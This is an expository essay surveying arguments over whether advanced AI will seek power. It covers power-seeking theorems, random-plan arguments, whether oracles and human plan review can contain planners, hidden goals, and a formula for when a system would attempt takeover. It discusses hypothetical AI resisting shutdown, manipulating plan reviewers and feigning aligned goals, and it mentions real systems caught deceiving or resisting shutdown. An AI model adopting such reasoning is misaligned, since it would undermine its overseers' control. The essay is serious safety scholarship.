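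In the shutdown example, suppose that designers reliably give shutdown a reward of 0.9 and that only the three other rewards are random. With g = 1, the agent avoids shutdown only if at least one of the three exceeds 0.9, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27. If a better planner discovers 30 alternatives to shutdown instead of three, the probability rises to 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 0.96. Thorstad would answer that training also shapes how a system values the outcomes it discovers. Turner and colleagues had conceded that designers try to specify good reward functions, but warned that functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. They therefore disagree about how well training shapes goals in situations that nobody foresaw.

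Thorstad also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the logic of the theorems, most agents would go there. If each of 30 dream states draws its own reward, the agent in the shutdown example prefers one of its three other outcomes with a probability of 3/33, or about 0.09. A defender can reply that a sensible agent would see all 30 as much the same, so they should share a single draw, which returns the probability to 0.75. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it gives up the counting argument. The proofs remain valid, but the count depends on which outcomes one treats as separate. The theorems take that list as given, so anyone who applies them has to justify it independently.

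### How much power, and at whose expense

A system that seeks power may still stop far short of disaster. Thorstad separates three claims that writers often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Power as Turner and colleagues define it is equally useful to an agent that wants to benefit humanity, and their theorems don't establish how much of it an agent would take or from whom.

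Thorstad also doesn't think a slightly wrong goal is enough to make a system dangerous. A system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To be dangerous, it would have to care far too little about whether it disempowers people, or care so much about something else that an achievable amount of it outweighed the harm. Marklund's example weakens this reassurance, because a small error in the goal produces the worst available result. But that result is only a steady small loss, so the example doesn't settle how small an error could be catastrophic.

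Thorstad adds that language models already understand moral limits. He asked GPT-4o, which he described as far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave moral reasons. A chatbot's answers are weak evidence of how it will act, and experiments on language models facing shutdown test behaviour more directly.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are randomly selected, and still finds less convergence than Bostrom did. Using standard decision theory, he finds that means-end rationality biases the agent towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its desires. It also biases the agent somewhat towards choices that keep more options available, because more plans begin with them. But such plans are less predictable, which counts against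 them, and Gallow wrote in a reply to a reader that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a given decision. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

Gallow's argument bears more directly on the theorems, because it changes the model of the agent and gets a more mixed result. It doesn't refute them, since they can be true of their own model even if a different model behaves differently. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that his result holds at least under total ignorance about an AI system's goals. Engineers are never that ignorant about a system they have trained, and what they know about its goals could make power-seeking more or less likely than his calculation suggests. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree with the critics that an agent can want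 power without wanting it enough to destroy everyone else. A nation-state, for example, can seek power without destroying its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least a little about the people who live in them.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that the claim may have limited predictive value. Without knowing an agent's final goals, one often can't tell which of its options gives it more power. For example, commanding a navy and running a great laboratory each open possibilities that the other closes. This is less of a problem for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, because very little would then be outside its reach. The claim is therefore more useful for predicting the behavior of the systems that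 would be hardest to stop than that of weak systems, which people can most easily study.

### Whether a planner keeps its goals

Bostrom's list of instrumental goals includes keeping one's present terminal goals, which would give an AI system a reason to resist correction. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute this item in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). They argue that means-end rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because it concerns only the means to goals the agent has. An agent that has dropped a goal therefore does not violate means-end rationality by no longer pursuing it.

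If the argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* is right, an AI system could abandon a goal without being irrational, but it wouldn't follow that a planner will do so. In online discussion of the paper, Southan quotes an objector who thinks that AI systems may well have preferences that preserve themselves. Such a system scores every future moment by its current utility function. The objector expects developers to build such systems because people are roughly like this, today's systems seem to be a little like it, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't.

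Bostrom's paperclip maker judges possible futures by its current goal, so it has a reason to keep that goal without a separate rule of rationality requiring it to. Gallow's finding that randomly chosen desires favour their own preservation supports the same conclusion. Southan, Ward and Semler's argument therefore applies to Bostrom's claim about what rationality requires, but doesn't affect the theorems about shutdown, which keep the reward function fixed. A system that scored each future by whatever goal it would have at that time would lack this reason to resist engineers changing its goal, though it might favour a new goal that was easier to satisfy.

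## Whether the danger lies in the plans or in the planner

The power-seeking theorems say that most possible goals lead to power-seeking, so critics can reply that training doesn't pick goals at random. Some writers think the danger remains even if the critics are right, because it lies in the plans themselves. They argue that nearly every plan that would achieve something extremely hard is dangerous, and that it hardly matters what kind of system wrote the plan or why.

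### A random plan that works

Rob Bensinger set out this argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write in some formal language, with each plan's probability depending on its length. All he knows about the plan is that it would achieve a technological goal far beyond human ability. His example is fast *whole-brain emulation*, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to think as the original does. He believes that if somebody pressed a button to carry out the plan, it would very probably kill everyone.

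Bensinger accepts that some successful plans for very hard tasks are safe, but he thinks the vast majority are not. One reason is that success at such a task usually takes knowledge and technology that would also be enough to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes steps to gather resources and remove threats. People are made of useful material, compete for resources such as food, water, air and sunlight, and could threaten the plan by building a rival AI system.

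The writer Zack Davis made the same point in a group discussion, where he called instrumental convergence a fact about reality, meaning the space of possible plans, and not about the psychology of AI systems.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth applies similar reasoning to curing cancer in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased dialogue based on a conversation with him. He imagines a list of all possible plans, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the plausible ones involve acquiring resources, usually in ways that are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan is unlikely to respect them by chance. Nobody in this example has chosen a plan or acted on one. Wentworth says the problem lies in "the actual raw difficulty of the search", though people place it in the AI system that makes decisions. An *oracle*, a system that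 only answers questions, would therefore have the same problem.

In a comment on the dialogue, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis (an open problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company, and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time, but it clearly fails for chess. Ngo was willing to concede that it works for taking over the galaxy, and asked why curing cancer should also count as dangerous. Another commenter suggested that danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it involves the real world. Ngo found that sensible, but still asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Bensinger's argument has the same gap, because it applies to "sufficiently" hard tasks but doesn't establish which tasks those are.

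One reader, commenting on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, also doubted that most successful plans drawn at random would be lethal. Seizing resources may make a plan more likely to succeed, but that alone doesn't show that most successful plans involve it. There could be many harmless plans, each with a slightly lower chance of success.

### A system that only writes plans down

In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated a related question in writing, with Nate Soares, also of MIRI, as moderator. Yudkowsky suggested thinking of a paperclip maximiser as a malfunctioning time machine instead of a mind. The machine produces whatever output will in fact lead to more paperclips. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, the machine may produce an output that kills them, even though it has no thoughts or wishes.

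Ngo asked about a system that writes plans for people to read but never carries them out. Yudkowsky asked how the system would choose which plans to show. If a superintelligent system is designing microscopic machines, he said, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the system sends DNA sequences directly to a laboratory or whether a person retypes them into an email.

Ngo then gave a more precise version of the example, in which the system receives a description of an imaginary situation and a goal, and outputs a plan for getting from one to the other. The plan would achieve the goal if the situation were real, but the system isn't trying to achieve anything in its actual surroundings. Ngo later summarised this as doing consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist. If somebody asks such a system how to cure a disease, it describes a cure, whereas a system with its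 own ends might write whatever would persuade the reader to give it more computing power.

Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a system might be noticeably less dangerous. But he doubted that training on imaginary problems would reliably produce a system that cared only about imaginary problems. Natural selection favored reproductive success without producing people who explicitly aim for it. He also pointed out that a plan that would kill or corrupt its readers in the imaginary situation might do the same to its real readers. And if somebody described the actual world to the system, it would plan for the actual world without any internal change.

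Soares distinguished between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed that the difference is real, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being dangerous. That is a good reason to expect somebody to add the line, since developers already turn language models into agents, but a weaker reason to think the planner is almost as dangerous before then.

Ngo also suggested limiting the system to a short, general description of its plan, which would leave less room to manipulate whoever carried it out. Yudkowsky replied that the danger depends on how hard the system has to work to find the plan. He said he could easily write a safe program that printed a message telling Ngo to save the world, but the message would be useless.

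Ngo would have accepted a system with some manipulative thoughts. He asked whether training could produce one that spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing microscopic machines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. Ngo was thinking of the first systems to exceed human ability, which he expected, like people, to be less single-minded than an ideal planner. Yudkowsky thought this difference from an ideal planner would already be fading in systems as capable as the greatest human scientists.

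Soares summarised Yudkowsky's position as "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". He imagined a plan for a start-up company that would make almost anyone who followed it rich. To work so reliably, the plan would have to include ways of dealing with competitors and unexpected setbacks, like a laser that refocuses in fog and corrects for mirrors in its path. People would want the plan not to correct for their own interference, such as shutting the AI system down. Soares thought this combination unnatural. But a plan on paper can overcome interference only if somebody carries out its steps, and whoever does so may notice what those steps are for.

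### Whether people can check the plan

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah considered this safeguard in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, from the same series of debates. He agreed that plans with a very large effect on the world require consequentialist reasoning. But he argued that if a system only states its plans, a plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for the people carrying it out to realise that it leads to an outcome they don't want. Shah didn't think this safeguard would work against arbitrarily intelligent systems, but he thought there was a reasonable chance that it would work until AI systems could help people prevent a catastrophe.

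Yudkowsky didn't think an AI would be much safer if it only produced plans for people to carry out. He argued that plans powerful enough to save the world are also powerful enough to be dangerous. His example was a superintelligent system's instructions for building microscopic machines. These might consist of megabytes of commands for placing atoms, and no human could check what they were all supposed to do. A system whose plans were too weak to have large effects would be safe but, in his view, practically useless.

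Wentworth's dialogue raises two further problems. Reviewers who can recognise a harmful plan may still have to read a great many before they find a good one. And if developers train an oracle to produce only plans that look reasonable, it may learn to produce plans whose harm is hard to see.

Reviewers can sometimes check a plan without fully understanding it. One reader of the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky suggested testing designs in simulations and isolated environments, which people could do even if they could never have invented the designs. Such tests would catch some harmful designs but miss any fault that appears only outside the test, as with the CoinRun agent. Reviewers also have to want to prevent the harm. Ngo, who was more hopeful than Yudkowsky about limited systems, still expected plenty of people to be willing to use them for things that could destroy the world.

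### Counting goals and counting plans

Turner replied to Bensinger and Davis in 2026, arguing that they were using the name "instrumental convergence" for a different idea. Instrumental convergence is a claim about most *goals*, whereas Bensinger claims that most *plans* that achieve a very hard goal are dangerous. Turner named Bensinger's claim *success-conditioned convergence*.

According to Turner, both claims depend on what he calls AI psychology as well as facts about the world. AI psychology covers anything that affects how a system computes its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb, and search method. The theorems about power, for instance, assume a certain relationship between a system's goals and its choices.

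The random-plan argument relies on a less obvious assumption. Whether most successful plans are dangerous depends on how much each plan counts. Bensinger weights plans by length and discards the ones that fail. Turner points out that this is an assumption about which plans an AI system will tend to choose. A system that is averse to lying and a system that hates people could face the same possible plans and choose different ones.

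Bensinger wrote in his MIRI essay that machine learning was on course to produce systems more like randomly drawn plans than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans, though he conceded in a note that neither was a particularly good approximation. He argued that people trust ordinary plans because the plans are weak or because human brains produced them, and that neither reason will apply to advanced AI.

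Quintin Pope, a researcher more optimistic about alignment, disputed the comparison in a reply copied into the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He argued that training does not draw at random from all the neural networks that would score well. One can describe any training method as a random draw if one chooses the probabilities to fit, so anyone predicting disaster has to explain how those probabilities differ from the ones in human learning. Pope also thought that training on human-produced material gives networks some humanlike tendencies.

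Another commenter suggested a better version of Bensinger's argument. The commenter argued that biology and culture affect which plans people come up with, and that large neural networks lack those influences, so the networks' plans will differ from ours far more than one person's plans differ from another's. This version is easier to test than the original, but it relies on a claim about planners.

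### Choosing a plan to cure a disease

Turner illustrates his distinction with a man in a long hallway. A one-way door at one end leads to a room of apples, and one at the other end leads to a room of bananas. The man has only a few minutes, so he can't eat both kinds of fruit, whatever he wants and however he thinks. But the layout doesn't determine which door he chooses.

Planning a cure for a disease works in a similar way. Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans, all equally long. The safe plans use volunteers and equipment the planner has permission to use, and each has a 70% chance of producing a cure. The harmful plans seize laboratories and test drugs on people without their consent, and each has a 90% chance. These figures are facts about the world, and they determine the *alignment tax*, the chance of success a system gives up by restricting itself to safe plans. Here the tax is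 20 percentage points.

The table shows how often four planners would choose a harmful plan. In one version of the world, 990 of the 1,000 plans are harmful, and in the other, 10 are.

| How the planner chooses | 990 harmful plans | 10 harmful plans |
|---|---|---|
| Draws at random from plans that work | 99% | 1% |
| Takes the plan likeliest to work | 100% | 100% |
| Takes the safe plan likeliest to work | 0% | 0% |
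| Uses a filter that misses 1% of harmful plans, then takes the remaining plan likeliest to work | over 99.9% | about 10% |

In Bensinger's thought experiment, a plan is drawn at random, so the number of harmful plans matters a great deal. It makes no difference when a planner simply maximises its chance of success, because that planner will choose a harmful plan if it is the one most likely to succeed, even if no other plan is harmful. A planner that reliably rejects harmful plans is safe in both versions, though it produces a cure only 70% of the time. So the proportion of successful plans that are harmful doesn't determine whether a strong planner will choose one.

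The last row is the most relevant to real safeguards, which make mistakes. The filter catches 99% of harmful plans, but with 990 to check it will almost certainly miss at least one, and the planner will rank that plan above every safe one. With 10 to check, it usually catches them all. Wentworth's concern about the size of the search matters here because a safeguard that works well when harmful plans are rare can be almost useless when they are common.

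Turner considers what happens as the alignment tax changes. If it is zero, safe plans work as well as harmful ones, so any danger comes from the way the planner chooses. But if all 1,000 plans had a 90% chance of success, a planner that picked one at random would still pick a harmful one 99% of the time in the first version of the world.

At the other extreme, no safe plan can succeed. Turner's example is the task of torturing everyone forever, where the danger lies in the task itself. He doesn't take Bensinger or Davis to be saying that hard tasks in general are like this. Between the extremes, the world determines how much success a planner gives up by choosing a safe plan, and whether it accepts that loss depends on how it chooses.

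Turner leaves open a weaker conjecture, that optimising a system hard for success will by default make it select dangerous plans, largely because unsafe plans are common. He isn't arguing that advanced AI will be safe. A defender of Bensinger could add that the world also influences what kind of planner training produces. If developers reward cures and harmful plans produce more cures, training may favour planners that choose harmful plans. Whether it does depends on what else the developers reward and how much harm they detect.

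### Verbal and real disagreements

Some of this dispute is about words. Turner agrees that the world can make safe plans scarce or less effective, and his opponents agree that a system could in principle choose safely. Bensinger writes that people need AI systems that draw from a much narrower and safer range of plans but are still powerful enough to be useful. Soares stressed that Yudkowsky thinks safety properties are hard, but not impossible, to obtain. Ngo and Yudkowsky also largely agreed on what the planner for imaginary situations would do if somebody gave it a real one, so it makes no practical difference whether they call it a consequentialist.

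Ngo and Yudkowsky differ over how much safer it would be to use an oracle, which only answers questions, instead of an agent. Ngo, whose central worry was agents that try to achieve goals, objected to Bensinger's essay because it treated the focus on agents as a misconception. An oracle should be much safer than an equally skilled agent if Ngo is right, but only a little safer if Yudkowsky is right and the questions are hard enough to matter. One way to test this would be to give both systems the same difficult tasks and see how often reviewers miss a harmful step in the oracle's plans.

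The size of the alignment tax is also a factual question, and it probably varies by task. It could be close to zero for designing a vaccine and very high for winning a war. Researchers can separately investigate what a trained system does when a harmful plan would work better than a harmless one by offering it both.

Even if developers learn to build planners that reliably choose safe plans, they may not want to sell them. In the disease example, a company with a safe planner would find a cure 70% of the time, while a less careful competitor would find one 90% of the time. Turner accepts that such competition could favour systems that maximise success, but sees this as an argument about which planners people will build.

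## Whether highly capable AI must plan in this way

A planner that ranks plans by their chance of curing a disease may choose a harmful one. A system that doesn't choose its actions by their results doesn't rank plans this way, so the argument about danger matters in practice only if capable AI systems are planners, or if developers can't make systems much more capable without turning them into planners.

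### Byrnes's two explanations

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that a system choosing its actions at random would accomplish no more than a clod of dirt. If an AI system founds and runs innovative companies for years, or invents new sciences, something must explain how it finds actions that work. Byrnes accepts two explanations. Either the system searches for actions that lead to a future it wants, or it does what a skilled person would do. He thinks today's language models mostly imitate people, and that they aren't ruthless by default because the people they imitate aren't.

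Byrnes expects superintelligent AI to be ruthless by default, whether it is a language model or a new kind of AI. He thinks a new kind is more likely, because language models that go on relying on imitation will never get far beyond what people already know. Any change that did take them far beyond human knowledge, he argues, would have to give them the full power of consequentialist reasoning.

His evidence is human history. People developed science and industry with the same kind of brain their ancestors had in Pleistocene Africa, and those ancestors had no texts on either subject to learn from. In the comments on his essay, Byrnes proposes a test in which millions of language models are sealed in a box containing a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, to see whether they invent new sciences. The models would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. If they kept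 whatever seemed right, Byrnes thinks their errors would build up until the project failed. If they checked ideas against some measure of success, he thinks that measure would act as a goal and, over the centuries, outweigh everything they had learned from people.

The weakest step is the claim that there are only two explanations. When readers questioned it, Byrnes conceded that conventional programming also achieves impressive things, but said he would have heard of any other approach that could plausibly reach superintelligence. His reply describes the state of research in early 2026 and can't rule out a third method. One reader suggested that people learn a good deal just by noticing what surprises them, which doesn't look much like imitating or pursuing a goal.

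Another reader asked why a system couldn't imitate both the way people invent things and their restraint. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which 1,000 people keep diaries while they spend a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. He thinks a language model trained on the diaries would learn category theory and the usual beginners' misconceptions, but not how to make sense of a subject that nobody has invented yet.

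Byrnes says he would definitely be confused if a company trained a system by reinforcement learning alone, with no human text to imitate, and the system was not ruthless. He would probably be confused if reinforcement learning changed a system so much that its written reasoning was no longer in a recognisable language, and the system still was not ruthless. Either result would weaken the link he draws between pursuing outcomes and ruthlessness, though he warns that he might find some way to explain the result.

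### The argument from hard science

Gillen and Barnett (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, reach a similar conclusion by considering scientific projects on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. Nobody can tell a system in advance which steps to take in such a project, so people have to specify the task by its result. The obstacles are also varied and new. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling for calculations too complicated to do directly.

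A system could in principle store a response to everything that might go wrong, but working out responses as obstacles arise takes far less computation. If a project has 20 stages and any one of 10 obstacles may turn up at each, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of obstacles, and the system only has to deal with the 20 obstacles that occur. Stored responses also fail against a kind of obstacle that nobody foresaw. The system must then work out a new response, and the only reliable way to recognise a successful one is to check that it still leads to the intended result. Gillen and Barnett conclude that a system able to do such science will behave approximately as a planner does, whatever its internal workings.

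They also define the kind of goal they mean. Let A stand for the system's early actions, S for the state of the world some time later, and G for whether the system has achieved its goal. The goal is consequentialist if

P(G | S, A) = P(G | S).

Once we know the outcome, learning what the system did tells us nothing more about whether it achieved its goal. If a doctor's goal is to get rid of a tumour, her success depends only on whether the tumour is gone. But whether she met the constraint of asking for the patient's consent depends on what she did at the time, regardless of whether the patient recovered.

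Under this definition, a system can have both goals and constraints, and Gillen and Barnett say that a powerful system need not pursue its goal by any means necessary. They expect danger because they think current training methods specify both goals and constraints too imprecisely. They also say that a constraint strong enough to be useful often requires the system to predict outcomes. For example, they suggest a rule against making a listener's beliefs less accurate through conversation. This rule would cover the fundraising program's hint at a pledge, but a system can't follow it without predicting how its words will affect the listener's beliefs.

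The argument depends on people wanting research to go much faster than they can follow. If researchers dealt with each new obstacle themselves, the AI system could get by with familiar methods, but Gillen and Barnett think the work would then go at close to human speed. A system that completed a project of this size mostly on its own, yet stalled whenever it lost one of its usual methods, would be evidence against their view, because it would have done the science without the flexibility they consider necessary.

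### One outcome for every task, or a different one for each

A system can plan well within each task without having preferences that persist from one task to the next. *Two Tales of AI Takeover: My Doubts* uses this point to divide the premise about planning into two assumptions. The *preference assumption* is that training will by default produce systems whose preferences about outcomes stay the same across tasks and extend beyond any single training session. The *planning assumption* is that such systems will choose their actions to satisfy those preferences.

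The essay accepts much of what Gillen and Barnett say about obstacles. Developers want AI systems that can get around difficulties, so the essay expects training to produce systems that plan in some form. But it doubts that these systems will have a lasting goal of their own. Gillen and Barnett at best show that in every task the system pursues some outcome, which may differ from task to task. The takeover stories need the stronger claim that the system pursues the same outcome in every task. The first claim doesn't imply the second, just as the fact that everyone has a mother doesn't imply that one woman is everyone's mother.

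An assistant might spend one session making sure that its user gets to a meeting next Thursday, and another investigating a scientific question. In the first session, it sets reminders and chooses a sensible hour, planning for something that will happen after the session ends. It chooses its actions in both sessions by the same standard, roughly "do what the user asks, helpfully and harmlessly", but it isn't trying to bring about a single state of the world across the two.

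Defenders of the preference assumption sometimes argue that lasting goals are simpler for a neural network to learn, because a limited goal is a general goal with a restriction added. The essay replies that some goals, such as baking bread or winning a particular chess match, have a natural end without any added restriction. Defenders also argue that only a few goals are the intended ones, while a great many lasting goals would lead a system to behave well during training, since it could be waiting to pursue them later. The essay answers with a parody borrowed from Pope. A program that draws pictures on request could secretly draw a llama first and then erase it. There are countless llamas it could draw, but nobody expects it to draw any of them. Likewise, the number of possible hidden goals is weak evidence that a system has one unless there is already a reason to expect a hidden goal. Training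 may even remove a hidden goal, since the goal would compete with the task that earns the reward.

These objections are strongest against the two stories the essay examines. In one, a system pretends to share its developers' goals so that it can pursue its own later. In the other, it comes to pursue reward for its own sake and seizes control to get more. Both stories require a goal that outlasts the task. Russell's coffee robot doesn't need one, because a single order for coffee gives it a reason to disable its off switch. One commenter imagined a typing error in a system's instructions turning it into a paperclip maximiser for a single session. If it could break into other computers, it could give the same instructions to fresh copies of itself, or write a new program with the permanent goal of making paperclips. The essay's author, replying to a different commenter, said that some risks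 from AI don't depend on either story.

Evidence against the preference assumption is hard to collect, because researchers might not detect a hidden goal. Supporting evidence would be easier to recognise. For example, a system might steer towards the same unrequested outcome in unrelated tasks, and do those tasks less well as a result, although nobody had trained it to pursue that outcome.

### Whether useful AI needs long-term goals

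Joe Carlsmith (2025) gives a related answer to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues in part that AI systems will end up with strange motives and that a superintelligent system acting on them would create a future with almost nothing that people value. Carlsmith, who was about to start work at Anthropic but wrote only for himself, accepts that this would happen if a system pursued slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force. But he argues that developers don't need to build such a system. They need one that follows instructions safely, and he thinks a system with quite strange motives can do this.

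The motives that matter most for this purpose are about the agent's own actions. An honest agent in Carlsmith's sense checks whether what it is about to do is a lie, and if so, doesn't do it. It will refuse to lie now even if refusing means it will tell five lies later, because it isn't trying to keep the total number of lies low. An instruction-following system would treat instructions the same way. If somebody tells it to shut down, it shuts down, even though it will follow no instructions afterwards.

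Carlsmith compares refusing forbidden actions with recognising cats. A program can sort photographs of cats reliably even if it represents cats in an oddly inhuman way. The oddities would matter far more if the task were to find the most catlike image possible, because the search would select for them. Refusal seems to him more like sorting photographs.

Yudkowsky has long argued that powerful agents will come to act as if they were maximising one consistent utility function, because agents that don't will waste resources. Somebody who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay a little for each trade and end up with the item she started with. Carlsmith replies that an agent that refuses to lie need not have circular preferences at any moment. One can describe it as caring a great deal on Monday about not lying on Monday, and on Tuesday about not lying on Tuesday. Time doesn't appear in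 the theorems about wasted resources, so he doesn't see how they rule this out. Even where inconsistency wastes resources, the waste may be too small to affect what developers build.

He makes a large concession, however. Companies will want some AI systems to pursue results over years, such as making money, and an instruction to make money gives a system some reason to seek power. Whether it does so depends on how the system weighs the attempt. Suppose that taking control would be worth A more to it than its best obedient option, that a failed attempt would cost it F, and that its aversion to such actions counts for I. If the attempt would succeed with probability p, the system tries only when

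pA > (1 − p)F + I.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that among an AI system's many complicated preferences, at least one will be open-ended, and that the system could always satisfy it a little better with more matter and energy. Carlsmith thinks they move too quickly from there to an attempt at takeover, because a system can want power without finding the attempt worthwhile. Suppose it would gain A = 1 by succeeding and lose F = 9 by failing. Even with no aversion to the attempt itself, it would try only if its chance of success, p, were above 90%. But as p approaches 1, the possible loss from failure stops mattering, and the system is deterred only if its aversion is at least as large as A for every route to power it can find.

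Carlsmith recognises this difficulty and lists the problem of the nearest unblocked route among the main obstacles to his proposal. He also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on systems smarter than people to refuse power. His optimism is mostly about systems of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research before anyone builds stronger ones. In 2025 he observed that AI systems caught deceiving people or resisting shutdown had mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task, and that none had clearly gone rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal. A clear case of that would count against his view, as would a pattern of systems refusing forbidden actions in ordinary tests but taking them in unfamiliar situations, and doing so more often as their abilities grew.

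### Amodei's objection to the single-minded planner

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, objects to this picture of AI as a planner in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He describes the usual argument as holding that if developers train a system on many kinds of tasks, and gaining power helps with most of them, the system will learn to seek power and keep doing so outside training. Amodei calls this a vague argument about incentives that people mistake for proof. He says one of its hidden assumptions is that an AI model is "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal".

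Amodei reports that Anthropic's researchers have found that a language model picks up many humanlike motives and characters, which the company calls *personas*, during *pretraining*, when it learns to predict human text. Anthropic compares a pretrained model to an author who has to understand the people in a story to write what they do next. Amodei believes that later training selects among these personas more than it gives the model a new goal. It can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its means from the goal alone.

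Having several goals would not by itself make a system safer. If a planner wants paperclips, staples and a hundred other things, more resources will help it get nearly all of them, and it has as much reason to avoid shutdown as a planner with one goal. Amodei's point about means is more important, because a system that has learned to write software as good programmers do may never consider whether more power would help it finish. Even if it understood the argument for seizing a data centre, it might carry on writing code.

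Amodei still considers catastrophe a real risk, but he rejects arguments from general principles that it is inevitable, or even probable. He thinks some strange behaviour will be coherent and persistent, and he expects models to become more coherent because longer tasks require it. A model might decide, for example, that it is in a video game which it wins by defeating all the other players. It might also pick up a power-hungry persona from fiction and want power without having worked out what the power is for. Good behaviour by current models can't settle his disagreement with Byrnes, because Byrnes also thinks current models aren't ruthless. Anthropic itself cautions that a persona isn't the same as the AI system that produces it.

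If Amodei is right, a model's character will continue to explain its choices as its tasks get longer. Researchers would have evidence for the simpler view he rejects if they could predict those choices better by asking which action best served some outcome, whatever character the model presented.

### Language models with growing amounts of reinforcement learning

Developers now follow pretraining with large amounts of reinforcement learning, often on problems in mathematics or programming where a computer can check the answer. So both of Byrnes's explanations apply to the systems people use, and it matters how much each explains.

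Byrnes holds that the abilities of language models come almost entirely from pretraining. He cites 2025 papers by Karan and Du, by Venhoff and colleagues, and by Yue and colleagues, which he says play down the role of reinforcement learning on checkable problems. A commenter objected that the share of reinforcement learning keeps growing, so conclusions from 2025 may not last. Another reader asked whether Byrnes would change his mind if reinforcement learning came to dominate training and models still weren't ruthless. He answered that computing power is the wrong measure of dominance, because a company could use more of it for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, and nearly all of the model's knowledge could still come from pretraining.

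A better test is whether the model could already do something before reinforcement learning, if only rarely. Suppose a pretrained model solves a certain problem in 1% of its attempts. It has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a more than 99% chance in 500. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 90%, the model has become far more useful, but it may only have learned to choose a method it already had. Byrnes says he would perhaps be confused if reinforcement learning produced results that had a probability of something like 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in the pretrained model, even with the cleverest ways of sampling its answers. No realistic number of attempts would produce such results, so reinforcement learning would have added something that imitation had not supplied.

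This test is about where a model's abilities come from, which may have little to do with how it uses them. Human writing describes fraud and cheating as well as honest work. If reinforcement learning only makes the highest-scoring methods more common, and cheating scores highest, the model will cheat more without learning anything new. Even if Byrnes is right that imitation supplies nearly all of a language model's ability, training on results could still make the model more ruthless.

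Several of his readers expected a better outcome. One was moderately optimistic that developers could build language models that pursue goals much as people do, including very good scientists and entrepreneurs who never do anything very dangerous. They accepted that long reinforcement learning might break the good character that developers had instilled, but thought it more than 50% likely that continued *character training*, which rewards a model for showing the intended values, would prevent this. Another commenter thought that language models with more reinforcement learning and some change to their memory could probably pass the sealed-box test, but that developers would probably make them ruthless by accident.

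Byrnes's main reply is that later learning will dilute the original training. After nine further rounds of learning, each as large as the first, the original training makes up only a tenth of the total. The optimists answer that every round can include character training. If it makes up 5% of each round, it remains at least 5% of the total however long the learning continues. Nobody in the discussion claimed to know whether 5% would be enough, which depends on how strongly the other 95% rewards results that a system with good character would give up.

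Developers could investigate this by training several copies of a model with the same character training but different amounts of reinforcement learning on long tasks, then giving each copy tasks in which a forbidden method works best. If the copies with the most reinforcement learning used the forbidden method no more often than the others, even on problems far too hard for the pretrained model, Byrnes's expectation of ruthlessness by default would look much weaker. If use of the forbidden method rose steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning, that would count against the optimists, especially if extra character training failed to reverse it.

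## Ruthless people as an analogy, and why most people are not ruthless

Both sides of this dispute reason from people, because humans are the most capable planners that anyone has been able to study for long. An analogy can show that something is possible, as birds show that things heavier than air can fly. It can also suggest how something would work, as a gliding bird suggests the shape of a wing. But an inventor can't learn from birds how likely his own machine is to fly, because that depends on how he built it.

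One clever and ruthless person is enough to show that skill at planning can exist without concern for others. How likely an AI system is to be like that person depends on what made the person ruthless and whether anything similar happens when developers train the system.

### The sociopath, the child and the heir

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes compares superintelligent AI to a sociopath, by which he means a system that is happy to lie, cheat and steal whenever it benefits, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies, including its own programmers. The sociopath's intelligence corresponds to the system's planning, and his indifference corresponds to a ranking of outcomes that gives other people's welfare no weight. The comparison doesn't involve cruelty or rage.

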